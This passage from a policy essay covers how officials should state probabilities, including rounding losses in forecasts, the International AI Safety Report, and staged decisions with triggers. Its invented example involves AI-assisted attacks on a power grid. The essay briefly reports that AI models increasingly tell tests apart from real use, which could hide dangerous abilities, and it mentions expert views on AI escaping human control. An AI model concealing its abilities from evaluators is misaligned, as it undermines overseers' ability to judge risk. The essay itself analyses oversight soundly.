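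The British government avoids bare percentages because readers might think the judgments are more precise than they are. Analysts have had the same worry. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes promoted the use of scores from 0/10 to 10/10 beside probability words in a Canadian intelligence unit. He reported that his colleagues resisted at first but got used to it, and that the numbers drew more attention to the analysts' judgments. In January 1976, two months before Sencer wrote his memo, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main series of reports, according to a history published by the CIA. *AIS terminology proposal* recommends that AI safety researchers adopt the IPCC's terms and print the number next to each term.

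Officials who let AI models draft their summaries have a further reason to keep the numbers in them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models turn known probabilities into words. Most models used words consistently, but the words didn't match the probabilities and tended to be hesitant.

### What rounding costs

A number is worth printing only if it carries more information than the word it would replace. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and checked how much accuracy it lost.

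They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.4², or 0.16, if the event happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table gives the average increase in the score.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven US categories | 0.7 percent | 6.1 percent |
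| Three categories, such as low, moderate and high | 11.8 percent | 236 percent |
| Two categories, such as likely and unlikely | 31.4 percent | 562 percent |

Most people's estimates lose very little accuracy on a seven-step scale but a lot with only two or three categories. Even untrained people working alone did 5.9 percent worse with three categories. This counts against the former analyst's argument in The Cipher Brief that the US scale is too fine and should have broader categories.

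The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their scores were nearly perfect before rounding. If a forecast of 2 percent is rounded to 7 percent and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is twelve times larger but still tiny. The change from 2 to 7 percent still matters to an official whose precaution breaks even at 4 percent.

The average forecast looked only 76 days ahead, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of dangers decades away. The most extreme numbers were also not always informative, since rounding forecasts near 0 or 100 percent worsened the average score across all forecasters but slightly improved the median score. An official can rely on the difference between 1 and 7 percent only if the forecasters have shown that they can tell such chances apart.

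### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. It is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC report, but it is clearer about the strength of the evidence than about likelihood. According to its introduction, the evidence is robust for some risks, such as software vulnerabilities, while the evidence for others comes from laboratory studies, modeling and theory. The report predicts in its summary that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but its introduction gives no probability range for "likely".

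According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report cautions that experts' views vary widely on how likely AI is to escape human control. A reader can't tell from this whether the experts' estimates range from 1 to 5 percent or from 0.1 to 50 percent. Scientists have good reason not to agree on a single figure for something so disputed, but they can publish the range of estimates, as the organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament did.

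### Staging the decision

A clear statement doesn't help much if officials have only one decision to make. Sencer gained a tactical advantage by tying mass vaccination to the deadline for making the vaccine. But as Neustadt and Fineberg point out in *Reflections*, this left everyone from him to Ford only two weeks to examine mass vaccination before committing to it. Officials can avoid this by first approving only the preparations that can't wait.

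Officials should publish the plan's assumptions, including the practical ones. One senior health official told Neustadt and Fineberg that the swine flu program had needed "a day around the table brainstorming Murphy's Law", the rule that anything that can go wrong will. The official thought this would have caught many of the problems, which "weren't so hard to think of, after all".

US intelligence analysts now have to answer part of Alexander's question. Under ICD 203, they should, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgments, and they must explain how a new judgment differs from an earlier one. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* contain similar rules. But analysts say only what would change their minds, not what the government would do in response. AI companies' "if-then" commitments connect a finding to a response, and twelve companies published or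 updated safety frameworks in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these frameworks differ in their thresholds and responses, and that there is no established way to check a company's decision that a risk is acceptable.

A plan needs both triggers and review dates. A trigger prompts action only when something happens, and the main evidence in 1976 was the absence of new outbreaks. A review fixed for July 1 would have made officials account for four months without one.

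Somebody outside the agency that wants the program should check the reasoning. Neustadt and Fineberg thought a White House science office, which didn't exist in March 1976, would have spared Ford from relying on one meeting with advisers chosen for the occasion. Whoever checks the reasoning also needs the authority to insist on answers. In January 1978 Califano's flu advisers had a list of specific questions, but nobody made them go through the questions one by one.

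### A worked example

Suppose a government is worried about AI-assisted attacks on the power grid. The numbers in this example are invented. In January 2027, an expert panel estimates a 4 percent chance that a cyberattack will cause a major blackout between July 2027 and June 2028, and puts the damage from such a blackout at $20 billion. The panel is mainly unsure whether, by the end of June 2027, attackers will have an AI that can complete a standard simulated attack without human help. It expects to raise its estimate to 15 percent if they do and lower it to 1 percent if they don't.

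These figures can be checked against one another. They fit only if the panel thinks there is a 3 in 14 chance, or about 21 percent, that an AI will pass the test:

3/14 × 15 + 11/14 × 1 = 4

If the panel thought a pass was as likely as not, its estimate in January should have been 8 percent.

The government can take two precautions. The first is to train crews to run substations by hand and lease spare equipment. This costs $60 million up to July and $40 million for the following year, and would avert a tenth of the damage. Once the crews are ready, the government can also disconnect the grid's control systems from outside networks for that year. This costs another $1.2 billion and would avert a further half of the damage.

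By July the first $60 million has been spent and can't be recovered. Keeping the crews costs $40 million and would save $2 billion in a blackout, so it breaks even if the chance of a blackout is 2 percent. Disconnecting the systems would save another $10 billion in a blackout and breaks even at a 12 percent chance. The government can calculate these thresholds in advance, so it can publish its plan in January.

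| Panel's estimate on July 1 | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 2 percent | Release the crews and equipment |
| 2 to 12 percent | Keep them ready |
| Above 12 percent | Disconnect the control systems |

Committing to everything in January would cost $1.3 billion and avert $480 million of damage on average, a net loss of $820 million. Under the staged plan, the government gains $560 million on average if the estimate rises to 15 percent (0.15 × $12 billion, minus $1.24 billion). The chance of that rise is 3 in 14, so the expected gain in January is $120 million, twice the $60 million cost of the first preparations.

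The January statement could read:

> There is about a 4 percent chance that a cyberattack will cut power to at least one million people for a day or more between July 2027 and June 2028. Individual experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 12 percent. Such a blackout would cost about $20 billion. Our confidence is low because the risk depends on whether attackers obtain an AI that can carry out a full attack alone. We are training crews now because that takes six months. If an AI passes our test by June 30, we expect the estimate to rise to about 15 percent and will disconnect the control systems. If none does, we expect it to fall to about 1 percent and will stand the crews down. We will publish the result on July 1 in either case.

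In July the government would report the new figure beside the old one and explain the change. The official phrases would not show a fall from 4 percent to 1 percent, because both figures are "almost no chance" on the US scale and a "remote chance" on the British one. The plan also needs a default response to unclear results. For instance, if an AI completed the attack only with hints from a human, the government could keep the crews ready while the panel met again. Experts who work for neither the grid agency nor an AI company should run the test and check the calculations.

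### Triggers that come too late

The danger may grow faster than officials can respond. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations published in July 2026, warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, "it may be too late to act on it".

Officials can partly solve this by setting the trigger earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI's ability at some dangerous task doubles every four months and that safeguards take six months to put in place. In those six months, ability will grow by a factor of 2<sup>6/4</sup>, or nearly three, so the trigger has to be at about 35 percent of the dangerous level. If preparation cuts the response time to one month, the trigger can be at 84 percent, and the government can wait for much better evidence.

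Tests can also miss the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now tell tests apart from real use more often, which could hide dangerous abilities. In the grid example, suppose the test misses 30 percent of the AIs that could carry out the attack. Then even if no AI passes, there is still a 7.6 percent chance that attackers have a capable one. The chance of a blackout is then about 2.1 percent instead of 1 percent, which is just enough to justify keeping the crews.

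For the fastest dangers, the government can restrict a product by default until tests are finished. Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the company first released the model only to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess it. The public release followed on July 9. Restricting products by default also delays harmless ones, and outsiders can judge whether the delay is worthwhile only if they know what the tests are meant to detect. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but chose not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (2026).

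### Blame and misquotation

Leaders have reasons to prefer vague statements. An official who calls a disaster "possible" can't be wrong, but one who puts the chance at 4 percent will look foolish to many people if it happens. ICD 203 tells analysts not to "avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", but no such rule binds presidents or company heads. Standard terms don't remove the politics either, as O'Reilly notes in *Uncertainty* that people also use the IPCC's calibrated language cynically.

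A published rule gives officials some protection, because a minister who stands the crews down at 1 percent can point to a threshold made public in January. Hindsight bias would probably weaken that defense after a blackout, so few officials will volunteer to publish such a rule. Whoever receives the advice has to demand the numbers. Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that a cabinet secretary who wants details from experts has to insist on them, because nobody else can or will.

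People may also quote a number without its conditions, as newspapers did in 2009 with Britain's worst case of 65,000 flu deaths. Officials can make such misquotation less likely by putting the time limit in the same sentence as the number and publishing a best estimate beside any worst case. People can just as easily drop the conditions from a warning given in words, and that mistake is harder to spot. Because the 2009 estimate was a number, anyone could compare a newspaper story with the published figure, and *The Times* corrected its wording.
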